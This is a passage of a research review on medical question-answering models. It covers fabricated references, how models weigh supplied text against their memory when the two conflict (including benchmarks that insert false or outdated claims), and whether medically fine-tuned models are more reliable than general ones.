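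Asking a model for references can also lead it to invent them. Kim, Sohn and colleagues asked both Llama and GPT-4o for references, and sometimes repeated a question until the answer had the right format. In Llama's answers, 38% of the references matched none of the retrieved passages, and the researchers couldn't trace 77% of those to any real source. In GPT-4o's answers, 10% of the references came from outside the passages, and the researchers couldn't trace 13% of those.

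Requiring quotations lets software check output more reliably, because it can search the source for the same words. *Evidotes* (2026) describes a system that adds research evidence and personal accounts to health posts on social media and shows quotations from its sources. Of its 621 quotations, 480 matched the source directly and another 121 were close paraphrases, so about 97% were faithful. A doctor then checked 50 claims based on faithful quotations and found that individual sources directly supported 43 of them. Five of the other seven combined information from several sources, so no single quotation could confirm them.

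## What a model does when the text and its memory disagree

Quoting a source faithfully helps a patient only if the source is right. GPT-4o-mini wrongly treats a blood clot as ruling out codeine. If a retrieved passage correctly states that it does not, the model can correct its mistake only by following the passage instead of its memory. But a model that readily follows passages will also follow a wrong one, and may then get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly without the text.

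Researchers call it a context-memory conflict when the text supplied to a model disagrees with the knowledge stored in its parameters. *SentryLine* and other recent papers on medical question answering focus mostly on outdated memory, while tests with false text mostly show models abandoning correct answers.

### Following the text or weighing it

The case for strict deference is that people can inspect a document. *SentryLine* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for cancer care, points out that knowledge stored in weights is hard to trace and becomes outdated as guidelines change. A hospital can choose its guidelines, replace them and see which one an answer relied on, none of which it can do with an association in the weights. Some developers have gone far in this direction. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, the treatment-planning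 part of Google's AMIE system searches only clinical guidelines.

The same paper also gives a reason for a model to weigh the supplied text rather than always defer to it. Guidelines come from formal meetings of many experts, so societies update them infrequently, and doctors are expected to reconcile them with newer evidence and their own experience. Guidelines can also contradict each other, as they do for chronic fatigue syndrome. *ARCagent* (2026), which deals with that condition, warns that ordinary retrieval returns the best-matching passage without flagging the disagreement. A model that always defers to the text would then give whichever answer the search ranked first.

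Which policy produces more right answers depends on how reliable the two sources are. Suppose the text is right with probability t, the model's memory is right with probability m, and their errors are independent. When only one of them is right, the odds that it is the text are:

t × (1 − m) to m × (1 − t)

If a vetted guideline is right 95% of the time and the model's memory 80%, then when the two disagree the odds are 0.19 to 0.04, or nearly 5 to 1, in favour of the guideline. If the memory is right 97% of the time and the text is a web page that is right 90% of the time, the odds are 0.097 to 0.027, or more than 3 to 1, in favour of the memory. Always following the text therefore suits a weak model with a well-kept collection much better than a strong model searching the open web.

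### An early test that included drug doses

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often models follow wrong text and how often they reject correct text. It used 1,294 questions on six subjects, such as Olympic records and recent news, each paired with a text that contained the answer. Of these questions, 249 were about drug doses and came from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians. The researchers altered the answer in the text, for example by multiplying a dose by a factor between 0.1 and 10, and checked whether the model adopted the altered answer.

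The table shows the results in per cent. The first two columns cover cases where the model's closed-book answer was right and the text was wrong, and the last covers the reverse. The remaining answers matched neither.

| Model | Followed the wrong text | Kept its right answer | Followed the right text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 |
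| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted corrections equally often, but GPT-4o adopted wrong text about twice as often. A model can therefore become harder to mislead without becoming harder to correct. (*ClashEval* also gives GPT-4o a "context bias" of 30.4%. This is half of 60.8% because it is a share of both kinds of case, weighted equally.)

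The right text raised GPT-4o's accuracy on doses from 57.8% to 86.3% and Claude Opus's from 56.6% to 82.7%. With the right text, both models still scored lower on doses than on any other subject, and GPT-4o reached 99% on names. Doses are possibly harder because a drug page lists several for different conditions and forms of the drug, so the model can copy the wrong one.

The 60.8% covers all six subjects, not doses alone. Wu and colleagues deliberately supplied far more wrong texts than a search normally would, so the figure is not an estimate of how often GPT-4o misleads users.

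### What decides the outcome

A model follows the text less often when it is more confident in its own answer, but the effect is modest. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the tokens in the answer it gave without the text. For every 10-percentage-point rise in that probability, the chance of following the text fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

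They also tried using confidence to choose between the model's answer with the text and its answer without it. Their software ranked the model's confidence in each answer against its other answers of the same kind, then kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following wrong text fell from 30.4% of cases to 10.7%, but errors from keeping a wrong memory despite correct text rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

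Confidence has a larger effect once the model has stated its answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 general-knowledge questions, such as who directed a film. When a sentence with a false answer came just before the question, GPT-5.5 repeated it 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.1%, even for famous films. In a second version, the model answered first and then received the sentence as a new source that disagreed. GPT-5.5 switched its answer in 94.6% of cases for obscure subjects but 71.0% for well-known ones.

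GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly with no text, so in many cases the text wasn't overriding a correct answer. A sentence followed directly by a question about it also looks like a reading exercise, so repeating the sentence may be a reasonable response.

A model also tends to adopt a wrong value from the text more readily when the value is plausible. One *ClashEval* question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. The reference answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without supplied text. It ignored texts giving 3 mg or 300 mg, but adopted one giving 45 mg. A dose one and a half times the maximum looks plausible but could still harm a patient, so a model's ability to reject absurd values offers little protection against the more likely mistakes.

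Models are more likely to follow a fluent passage than a bare statement. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models on questions about capital cities, giving them a false answer either in one sentence or in a passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. Every model was more likely to give the false answer after the passage than after the single sentence. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Jeripity Venkata notes that models kept their own answer about 47% of the time in a 2021 study that swapped names in existing passages, and the swaps left clues that something was wrong. In a 2024 study with fluently written counter-evidence, models followed the text about 96% of the time.

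Several passages that agree can override a model's memory, and adding passages on other points can make the model less likely to follow a false one. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o followed the wrong text in 38% of cases instead of 58%. Both GPT-4o and Claude Opus also followed correct text less often, with GPT-4o falling from 90% to 87% and Claude Opus from 90% to 78%.

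Repetition has the opposite effect to dilution. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that models relied more on a contradicting passage when it was repeated several times. The effect was about as large as that of adding an explanation of why the passage contradicted the model's view. Repeating a passage adds no evidence, so a model that behaves this way is responding partly to the amount of text.

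The prompt's instructions have the largest effect. Jeripity Venkata gave five models the same false sentence with two instructions. All five repeated the false answer every time when told to use only the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 repeated it 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8% and DeepSeek V3 71%.

Sun and colleagues found much weaker resistance in GPT-5.2. When told to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% if the accompanying passage agreed with its own answer, 33.7% if a plausible passage contradicted that answer, and 71.8% if the contradicting passage was implausible. The plausible passages came from real sources, and the questions had more than one documented answer, so switching to the passage's answer broke the instruction but wasn't necessarily a factual error. A single made-up sentence is probably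 easier to ignore than real evidence.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as explicit instructions. Fouilhé and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B for a capital city in two ways, as a question and as a sentence to complete that began with "Of course". The rate at which it answered from memory differed by 95 percentage points between the two. No single percentage can describe how much a model relies on the text it is given, so a hospital would have to test the exact prompt it plans to use.

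Conflict between text and memory also affects models that grade other models' answers. In one case from Sun and colleagues, the question was whether toothache can be treated at home, and the passage recommended absurd remedies. The answer key, based on the passage, was "yes". GPT-4o marked an answer that followed the passage as incorrect because the remedies were dangerous. Its medical judgement was sensible, but the grade was wrong because the task was to compare the answer with the key.

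### One false claim added to a medical question

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest medical test of this kind. It drew 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five existing sets, including MedQA and MedMCQA, and tested seven models in 11 configurations, some of which differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a false sentence supporting each wrong option and a true sentence supporting the right one.

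Each configuration answered the questions by themselves, then with one false sentence, then with all the true and false sentences together. The table shows per cent accuracy for six of the configurations and the average of all 11. The last column shows the share of originally right answers that became wrong after one false sentence.

| Configuration | Question alone | One false claim | True and false claims | Right answers lost to one false claim |
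|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 81.3 | 53.0 | 85.0 | 36.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 75.6 | 47.5 | 81.6 | 39.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 83.5 | 29.9 | 82.1 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6 | 30.6 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0 | 27.1 | 49.5 | 65.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7 | 22.2 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Average of all 11 | 71.1 | 38.0 | 70.5 | 51.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model on the original questions but lost nearly two thirds of its right answers when the questions included a false sentence, so exam scores don't predict resistance to false claims. Most of the lost answers, 45.4 of the 51.5 points, moved to the option that the false sentence supported, so the models were mostly adopting the claim rather than just becoming confused.

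Average accuracy recovered almost fully, to 70.5%, when the models saw true and false claims together, but many individual answers changed. Based on each configuration's accuracy and loss rate, the models switched from right to wrong on about 12% of all questions and from wrong to right on about 11%. The gains are unsurprising because one of the claims supported the right option.

MedGemma, Google's open medical model, did not recover. Its accuracy was still 13 points lower with the mixed claims than with none, and it missed 52% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 4% for GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning. MedGemma was the only medically trained model in the test and is probably much smaller than the commercial models, so this result alone can't show whether medical training was responsible.

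Models were much less likely to abandon a right answer when the claim against it was presented as the patient's own belief. Such claims overturned 18.5% of right answers, compared with 65.2% for claims with no source and 69.5% for claims attributed to a guideline, discharge note or hospital protocol. An official label added only about four points on average, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were misled more often by claims with no source than by claims with an official one.

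The content of the supplied text also mattered. False exceptions to a treatment rule, such as invented contraindications, overturned 64.1% of right answers, and incorrect numerical thresholds overturned 60.9%. Irrelevant details presented as important overturned 20.9%. Exceptions and thresholds are also the kinds of fact that models tend to know least well.

More reasoning did not reliably help. With it, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost slightly fewer right answers, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 54.0% of its right answers with medium reasoning, up from 37.5% with minimal reasoning. A model that starts from a false premise may use the extra reasoning to build a better argument for the wrong option.

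### How harmful the wrong answers were

Zhou and colleagues asked 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers from seven countries to review 89 answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reviewers judged that 34 answers (38.2%) were wrong, relied on the false claim and could cause serious harm. Another 41 were wrong with low or moderate potential for harm. Only five gave the right answer and rejected the claim.

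The 38.2% is the share of reviewed answers, not of all answers, that could cause serious harm. The reviewed sample must consist mostly of misled answers, because at least 84% of them were wrong, while these three configurations lost only 36% to 65% of their right answers in the main test. Where two reviewers assessed the same answer, the figure uses the more severe rating. It would fall to 20.2% if both had to give the worst rating.

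The panel also reviewed the questions, and judged that the original answer clearly remained the best one in 84% of them and that the added sentence was clearly false in 73%. Some of the models' changes of answer may therefore have been defensible. That doesn't account for the harm, because the share of potentially seriously harmful answers was higher, at 44.6%, among the questions where the added sentence was clearly false.

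### How far this resembles retrieval

An added sentence written to support a wrong answer differs from a typical retrieved passage. Most passages that a search returns are irrelevant or true, and a false statement in a real document usually appears among true ones and isn't aimed at one exam answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) compared made-up test passages with real evidence retrieved for checking claims. Knowledge conflicts were rare in the real evidence, and the artificial tests exaggerated their effects.

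*MedMisBench* also presents the sentence as part of the case, so the model has no reason to doubt it. If the case states that a hospital's protocol requires a certain treatment, a junior doctor might follow it too. The 51.5% is best read as a measure of what happens once a false claim is in the prompt. How often false claims reach the prompt depends on the documents and the search.

Zhou and colleagues tested two ways to keep models from losing right answers when the added context is false. A warning that the context might be false reduced the share of right answers lost by 10 to 14 points in three models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the original questions fell from 85.3% to 81.5%. Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web helped much more. On a set of 93 very hard questions, it lost 22 of 27 right answers (81.5%) without search and 5 of 31 (16.1%) with it, though the exact size of the benefit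 is uncertain because the counts are small. Retrieval can evidently protect against a false claim when it brings in independent evidence.

### Guidelines that have been replaced

A collection can contain bad advice without anyone having written a false claim, because medical advice goes out of date. Doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after heart attacks that left the heart pumping normally, and recommended vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures. Guideline bodies later withdrew or narrowed both recommendations, but the old documents still match a search as well as the new ones do.

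In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official advice, 87 in medicine and the rest in law, software and platform policy. For each reversal, they gave models a short statement of the old recommendation with its year, and counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the statement answered incorrectly with it.

With no instruction to trust the document, Llama 3.1 lost 30% of its right answers and Qwen2.5 lost 37%. When instructed to prefer the document over their prior knowledge, they lost 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 right medical answers, probably also with that instruction. The higher figures partly measure how well the models follow instructions, but developers often give similar instructions to keep answers based on the supplied text.

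The open models followed current documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they were able to use supplied text. This differs from Augenstein's finding that supplied text is less likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time than about fixed ones. The statements in Ahmed and colleagues' test were short and direct, which may have made them unusually easy to follow.

A strong model has more to lose from outdated text because it has more right answers to begin with. Suppose GPT-5.5 answers 95% of these medical questions correctly closed-book and 98% with a current document. If an outdated document overturns 74 of every 83 right answers, its accuracy with one is about 10%. Under the break-even formula for retrieval, the search would have to return the current document for at least this share of questions:

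(0.95 − 0.10) / (0.98 − 0.10) ≈ 97%

The same calculation for GPT-4o on *ClashEval*'s dose questions gives a threshold of about 58%, assuming the model follows wrong doses as often as it follows other wrong answers. These thresholds apply only to questions where the alternative to a good passage is a wrong one, which are a small share of what people ask.

Ahmed and colleagues found that large models could use a stated expiry date for medical advice but did not infer one from the document's age. For 50 of the reversals, the researchers kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

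Few collections record expiry dates, however. *SentryLine* reports that no earlier clinical question-answering system detected superseded recommendations. Ranking newer documents higher partly compensates. It reduced the losses by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate, but it can rank the outdated document higher when they are wrong.

### Retracted papers and copied notes

A journal retracts a paper when its findings can no longer be relied on, but a passage from the paper reads the same afterwards. Unless the search software checks for retractions, the model has to recognise the paper as retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles, without web access. The models answered that the article had not been retracted in 82% to 88% of cases.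 They wrongly labelled articles as retracted only 28 times for 34,070 sound articles, so they seem to answer "not retracted" unless there is strong reason to answer otherwise.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* shows that chatbots can base answers on retracted findings. The researchers wrote 93 questions based on retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted articles, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. ChatGPT-4o was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek's low number may come from failing to identify the papers rather than from detecting the retractions. Ordinary questions would lead to retracted papers far less often.

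Errors in a patient's record are harder to guard against because there is no public list of corrections. Doctors often copy text from earlier notes into new ones, and *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* points out that this duplicates outdated information. AI-written notes can introduce further errors. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* describes drafts that state a diagnosis more firmly than the evidence supports, or drop the words that marked it as uncertain.

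Neither paper measures how often such errors mislead a model that later reads the record. But if one note records a suspected allergy as confirmed and five later notes repeat it, the model would read six statements that sound like a doctor's. Repetition increased reliance in Sun and colleagues' tests, and clinical framing overturned most right answers in *MedMisBench*. The allergy error would combine the two, and the model could not tell from general medical knowledge that the patient has no allergy.

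## Whether medically trained models are more reliable than general ones

Studies that compare medical and general models reach opposite conclusions, and much of the disagreement comes from which models they compare. Extra medical training should reduce the errors that come from missing facts, but a model can know a lot of medicine and still be unreliable. Google's MedGemma gave up about two thirds of its right answers when *MedMisBench* added a false claim to the question.

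### What medical training might add or damage

One argument for domain tuning is that training on a medical collection exposes the model to rare facts many more times. Two medical models with only 7 and 13 billion weights did at least as well as the GPT and Claude models on Li and colleagues' test of single facts. Medical training also gives a model practice with medical abbreviations and drug names.

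Medical training might also make up for some of what a small model lacks, and a small model can run on a hospital's own computers. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, list the obstacles to using the largest commercial models in hospitals: companies disclose little about them, they cost a lot to use, and sending them patient data raises privacy concerns. However, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the 4-billion-weight MedGemma model, built on Google's general Gemma 3, is not meant for deployment without further clinical fine-tuning.

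Medical training may not make a model more reliable, because it changes the same weights that hold the model's other abilities. Training on journal articles teaches a model to continue an article. It gives no practice in answering requests and may weaken the model's ability to follow them. Developers can limit this by mixing in earlier training material. In *CURE-MED*, Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained medical models on one group of languages after another, drawing 85% of each new stage's material from the earlier stages.

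Training a model on facts that are new to it carries a different risk. Suppose a model's weights hold no information about an obscure syndrome, and a training example pairs a question about which gene causes it with the right answer. Training on the example makes the model more likely to name that gene, but it also rewards giving a definite answer that nothing in the weights supports. Thousands of such examples could train the model to name a gene whenever someone asks for one.

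*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) used general rather than medical facts and varied the share of training questions whose answers Google's PaLM 2 did not already know. The model learned those answers more slowly than the others. As it learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had known before the training. Stopping the training early avoided most of these added mistakes.

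In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), however, most of the errors that fine-tuning introduced were only in format or length. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training on unfamiliar cancer recommendations raised accuracy. But a better score on the subject taught doesn't rule out more confident errors on other subjects, so the risk Gekhman and colleagues identified remains plausible for medical models.

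### Training against retrieval in a controlled trial

Developers can give a model medical knowledge through training or in the prompt. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, compared the two approaches using Gemma 3 4B, a general model, and MedGemma 4B, a medically trained model of the same size and design. Each model answered the 1,273 four-option questions in MedQA's test set, with and without retrieved text. Both ran compressed to about four bits per weight, which made them small enough for an ordinary computer. They answered every question three times at a nearly deterministic setting, and the majority answer counted, though the three answers agreed at least 99% of the time.

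The document collection consisted of the explanations that accompany MedMCQA's training questions, without the questions. The software searched it using the question and all four answer options, discarded passages that were too dissimilar, and put up to three of the rest in the prompt, with a warning that they might be irrelevant.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
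| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% | +0.9 |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% | −1.9 |

MedGemma's advantage was 6.8 points without retrieval and 4.1 with it. Even with retrieved text, Gemma did not catch up with MedGemma.

Because every set-up faced the same questions, Buskila could use McNemar's test, which ignores questions that both set-ups got right or both got wrong. If b is the number that only one of them got right and c is the number that only the other got right, the test statistic is:

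(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Without retrieval, only Gemma answered 144 of the questions correctly, and only MedGemma answered another 231 correctly. McNemar's test statistic, with continuity correction, is therefore (231 − 144 − 1)²/375 = 19.7. Two equally good models would produce a value above 3.8 only about 5% of the time, and one as high as 19.7 less than once in 10,000 trials. Comparing each model with and without retrieval gives 0.3 for Gemma and 1.9 for MedGemma, so chance could explain both changes.

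The retrieved text still changed many answers. With it, Gemma got 156 questions right that it had got wrong without it, and 145 wrong that it had got right. For MedGemma, the numbers were 124 and 148. These gains and losses, on more than a fifth of the questions, largely cancelled out in the averages, though some may come from differences in the wording of the two prompts.

The trial also doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Based on the same counts, the true effect of retrieval on Gemma could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 3.5. That range includes the 2.8 points GPT-4o gained on MedQA in Li and Zhu's test.

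One exam can't support Buskila's general conclusion that choosing a medical model is a more reliable way to improve a small local system than building a search pipeline. Other studies had also found that retrieval helps little with MedQA's patient cases. Explanations of Indian exam questions are not an authoritative source, and the trial didn't measure how many of the retrieved passages were relevant. The search may have failed, or a model this small may have struggled to combine three passages with a long question. Compression may also have harmed one model more than the other.

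MedGemma's gain on MedQA could also come from training on exam questions. MedQA is public, so either model could have seen its questions in training. Buskila sees no reason to think this favoured MedGemma, but the developers of a medical model are more likely to train it on questions in the same style. That would raise its exam score without necessarily making it more reliable when a patient asks about codeine.

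### Comparisons between unlike models

Kim and colleagues found the opposite, that medical models hallucinated more than general ones. They gave seven general and four medical models seven tasks designed to reveal hallucinations. For the median general model, 76.6% of answers were free of hallucinations, compared with 51.3% for the median medical model. Their test statistic implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general model with a medical one. MedGemma's share of answers free of hallucinations ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

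The models differed in much more than medical training. In an earlier version of the study, the medical models were PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca-13B and AlpaCare-13B, all based on early Llama models. The general models included OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.0, which came out later and were developed with far more resources. The result can help someone choose among these models, but it can't show how medical training affected any of them.

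The neuron study by Vankadaru and colleagues has the same problem. Three medical models got 45% to 57% of questions wrong, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 21% wrong. The medical models were built on the first Llama, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all older than Llama 3.1. If each new generation of general models improves by more than medical training adds, a medical model can be better than its own base and still make more errors than a newer general model of the same size.

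*HIVMedQA* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of comparison. The researchers wrote or adapted 42 open questions about HIV care, from how doctors diagnose the infection to detailed patient cases. They also added versions of the hardest cases with a misleading detail, such as a recent patient with similar symptoms and a different disease. Ten models answered each question five times, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with reference answers. A higher safety score means less potential for harm.

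| Model | Comprehension | Reasoning | Factual recall | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.12 | 4.03 | 4.49 | 4.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.08 | 3.98 | 4.43 | 4.85 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 4.38 | 4.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.89 | 3.68 | 4.21 | 4.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.63 | 3.51 | 3.94 | 4.59 |
| Meditron 3 70B (medical) | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.90 | 4.68 |
| Med42-v2 70B (medical) | 3.61 | 3.45 | 3.90 | 4.55 |

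The two best models were general ones, and Llama 3.3 beat two medical models of its own size. But Med42-v2 is based on Llama 3, an earlier release, so Llama 3.3's lead may reflect Meta's improvements between the two releases. Med42-v2 also left several questions unanswered, which lowered its average.

MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B are much more comparable, and the medical model scored higher on all four measures. Its largest advantage was 0.44 points in factual recall, which extra medical text should improve. It also led by 0.36 points in reasoning, so this test showed no sign that medical training weakened reasoning. The exact differences are uncertain because the test used so few questions and only one AI judge.

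Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the answers without a reference answer. All the scores rose, by 0.73 on average, and Med42-v2's rose most, by 0.95. Medical wording may make a weak answer look better than it is, which would matter for any study that uses an AI judge to rate medical models without a reference.

### Each medical model against its own base

To isolate the effect of medical training, Jeong and colleagues compared each of seven medical language models with the model it was built from. The models had 7 to 70 billion weights and dated from 2023 and 2024. They answered questions from 13 multiple-choice sets, including MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and nine medical subjects from MMLU.

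A prompt can favour one model over another, so the researchers chose one separately for each model. They tried 110 combinations of 11 formats and 10 sets of three worked examples, and kept the one that scored best on practice questions. They randomly resampled the test questions 10,000 times to see whether the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

The medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of the comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%. The remaining 49.8% were ties, but a tie means only that the test couldn't distinguish the two models, and some of the question sets are small. The method slightly favored the base models. If a medical model had a recommended prompt format, the researchers used it and chose only the examples in the prompt, whereas the base model could use the best of 11 formats. Despite this disadvantage, BioMistral-7B was the only medical model to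 beat its base model consistently, although both scored poorly.

These results differ from what the medical models' developers had reported. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) suggest why in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. The developers of OpenBioLLM, Clinical-Camel and BioMedGPT-LM had published no comparison with the base model. Other developers had made the comparison but had not tested whether the difference could be due to chance.

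This extended study covered ten medical models and added questions about clinical notes, such as whether a note shows that the patient has diabetes, or what an abbreviation in it stands for. On these questions, the medical models did better in 26.7% of comparisons and worse in 56.7%. Because the answer was in the supplied note, these results are good evidence that medical training can weaken a model's use of supplied text. Many of the models had been trained mainly on published papers, which are very different from hurried notes full of jargon and grammatical errors.

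*MedHallu* (2025) tested whether models can recognise false answers to 10,000 medical questions. Here too, general models could outperform medical ones when the prompt included the relevant knowledge. The comparison does not separate the effect of medical training from those of model size and age, so it is weaker evidence than the clinical notes.

Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on a test's training questions. The medical models then scored an average of 1.6% higher on knowledge questions, but no better overall on clinical notes.

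Newer medical models compare more favorably with the general models they were trained from. Onyame and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct to reason about medical questions in 13 languages, including Amharic, Yoruba and Swahili. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Weights (billions) | Before medical training | After medical training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.2 | 28.3 |
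| 3 | 10.8 | 42.9 |
| 7 | 29.6 | 54.4 |
| 32 | 49.7 | 70.0 |

The gains are large at every size, but the test favoured the trained models. The test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, and GPT-4o had written them all from one health website. The researchers had also removed from the dataset any question that three small general models all answered correctly. Two of those models were Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, so this lowered the starting scores.

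Other medical models in the same test had mixed results. BioMistral-7B got 4.8% right and Mistral-7B got 15.2%, the reverse of Jeong and colleagues' finding for that pair. OpenBioLLM-8B got 36.6% right and Llama 3 8B got 28.9%. But OpenBioLLM answered in the language of the question only 1.5% of the time, compared with 31.6% for Llama, so someone who asked it a question in Swahili would probably not have been able to read the answer.

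### Textbooks and patient cases

The type of medical text a model is trained on matters as well as the amount. In *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on textbook-style material, patient cases or mixtures of the two, using the same number of tokens each time. The cases came from exam questions and from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. Each hospital case was limited to what doctors would have known at a given point in the patient's stay.

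The two kinds of text strengthened different directions of recall. The table shows Qwen's scores in per cent.

| Task | Before training | After textbooks | After cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease to its symptoms | 53.2 | 64.7 | 57.7 |
| Typical symptoms to diagnosis | 26.8 | 30.2 | 35.1 |
| Unusual symptoms to diagnosis | 17.6 | 24.4 | 28.3 |
| Hospital record to diagnosis | 72.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 |

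This fits the evidence that models recall facts more easily in the direction they learned them. A model trained on textbooks could describe a disease well and still fail to recognise it in a patient.

The researchers also assigned a main cause to each of Qwen's wrong answers. Errors from missing knowledge fell from 229 before training to 195 after training on textbooks and 182 after training on cases. Judging the cause of an error from the finished answer is unreliable, but the total number of errors fell too. Cases seem to teach facts about as well as textbooks do, and they also give the model practice in applying those facts.

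The benefit depended on the starting model. Qwen's accuracy on MedQA rose from 50.4% to about 56% after training on either textbooks or cases. Llama's accuracy went from 54.0% to 53.3% with textbooks and 54.5% with cases, so an average across models would have hidden the difference between them.

For tasks based on hospital records, Fan and colleagues also tested the official general-purpose versions of both models, which Alibaba and Meta had already instruction-tuned. The case-trained Qwen beat its official version on all five tasks, and the case-trained Llama beat its official version on four. For example, in predicting where a patient would go after leaving hospital, the case-trained Qwen was right 52% of the time, the official version 43%, and the textbook-trained version 26%.

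The case-trained models' clear advantage over the official ones may not carry over to another hospital, because the test cases came from the same database as the training cases. The accuracy scores are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 cases per task, so differences of a few points mean little.

### How much of the gain is instruction tuning

Fan and colleagues started from models without instruction tuning, to be sure that any new ability came from their own training. But their training examples were questions with answers, so the models learned both medicine and how to answer questions. Some of Qwen's six-point gain on MedQA may come from learning how to answer questions.

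PubMedQA tests reading if the prompt includes the abstract and knowledge if it doesn't, so it helps to separate the two. GPT-4 scored only 39.6% when Xiong and colleagues withheld the abstracts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 75.0% in Fan and colleagues' study before any extra training, so it almost certainly had the abstracts. Qwen started at 53.0% and rose to 64.8% after training on textbooks, 70.4% after cases and 74.4% after one of the mixtures. Since the abstract already contained the evidence, Qwen probably improved mainly at reading it and answering in the required form. Llama could already do this, and its scores after training were between 71.8% and 75.2%.

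Xiong and colleagues' results also allow a comparison in which search software had to find the abstracts. Meditron 70B, which its developers built on Llama 2 70B, averaged 6.8 points more than Llama 2 across all the question sets, both with and without retrieval. But on research questions, retrieval helped Llama 2 nearly twice as much as it helped Meditron. Meditron may have made less use of the abstracts, or it may have been able to answer more of the questions without them. The two models may also have had different instruction tuning.

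Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, provide a more direct view. They calculated a "tuning vector" for each medical model:

tuning vector = weights after tuning − weights before tuning

They then subtracted this vector from each medical model and tested the result, which by the vector's definition is the base model. The experiment therefore compares each medical model with its own base. The table shows average accuracy on ten medical tests.

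| Medical model | Starting model | Was the starting model instruction-tuned? | Starting model's accuracy | Medical model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Aloe-8B-Alpha | Llama 3 8B | No | 25.3% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | No | 74.4% | 80.2% |
| MediPhi | Phi-3.5-Instruct | Yes | 78.9% | 79.3% |

Llama gained 47 points from medical training, but most of that improvement must have come from learning to answer in a valid format. The starting model did so only 55% of the time, and it scored 9.4% on one of the multiple-choice tests, which is worse than guessing. MediPhi's starting model could already answer in a valid format, and medical training added only half a point.

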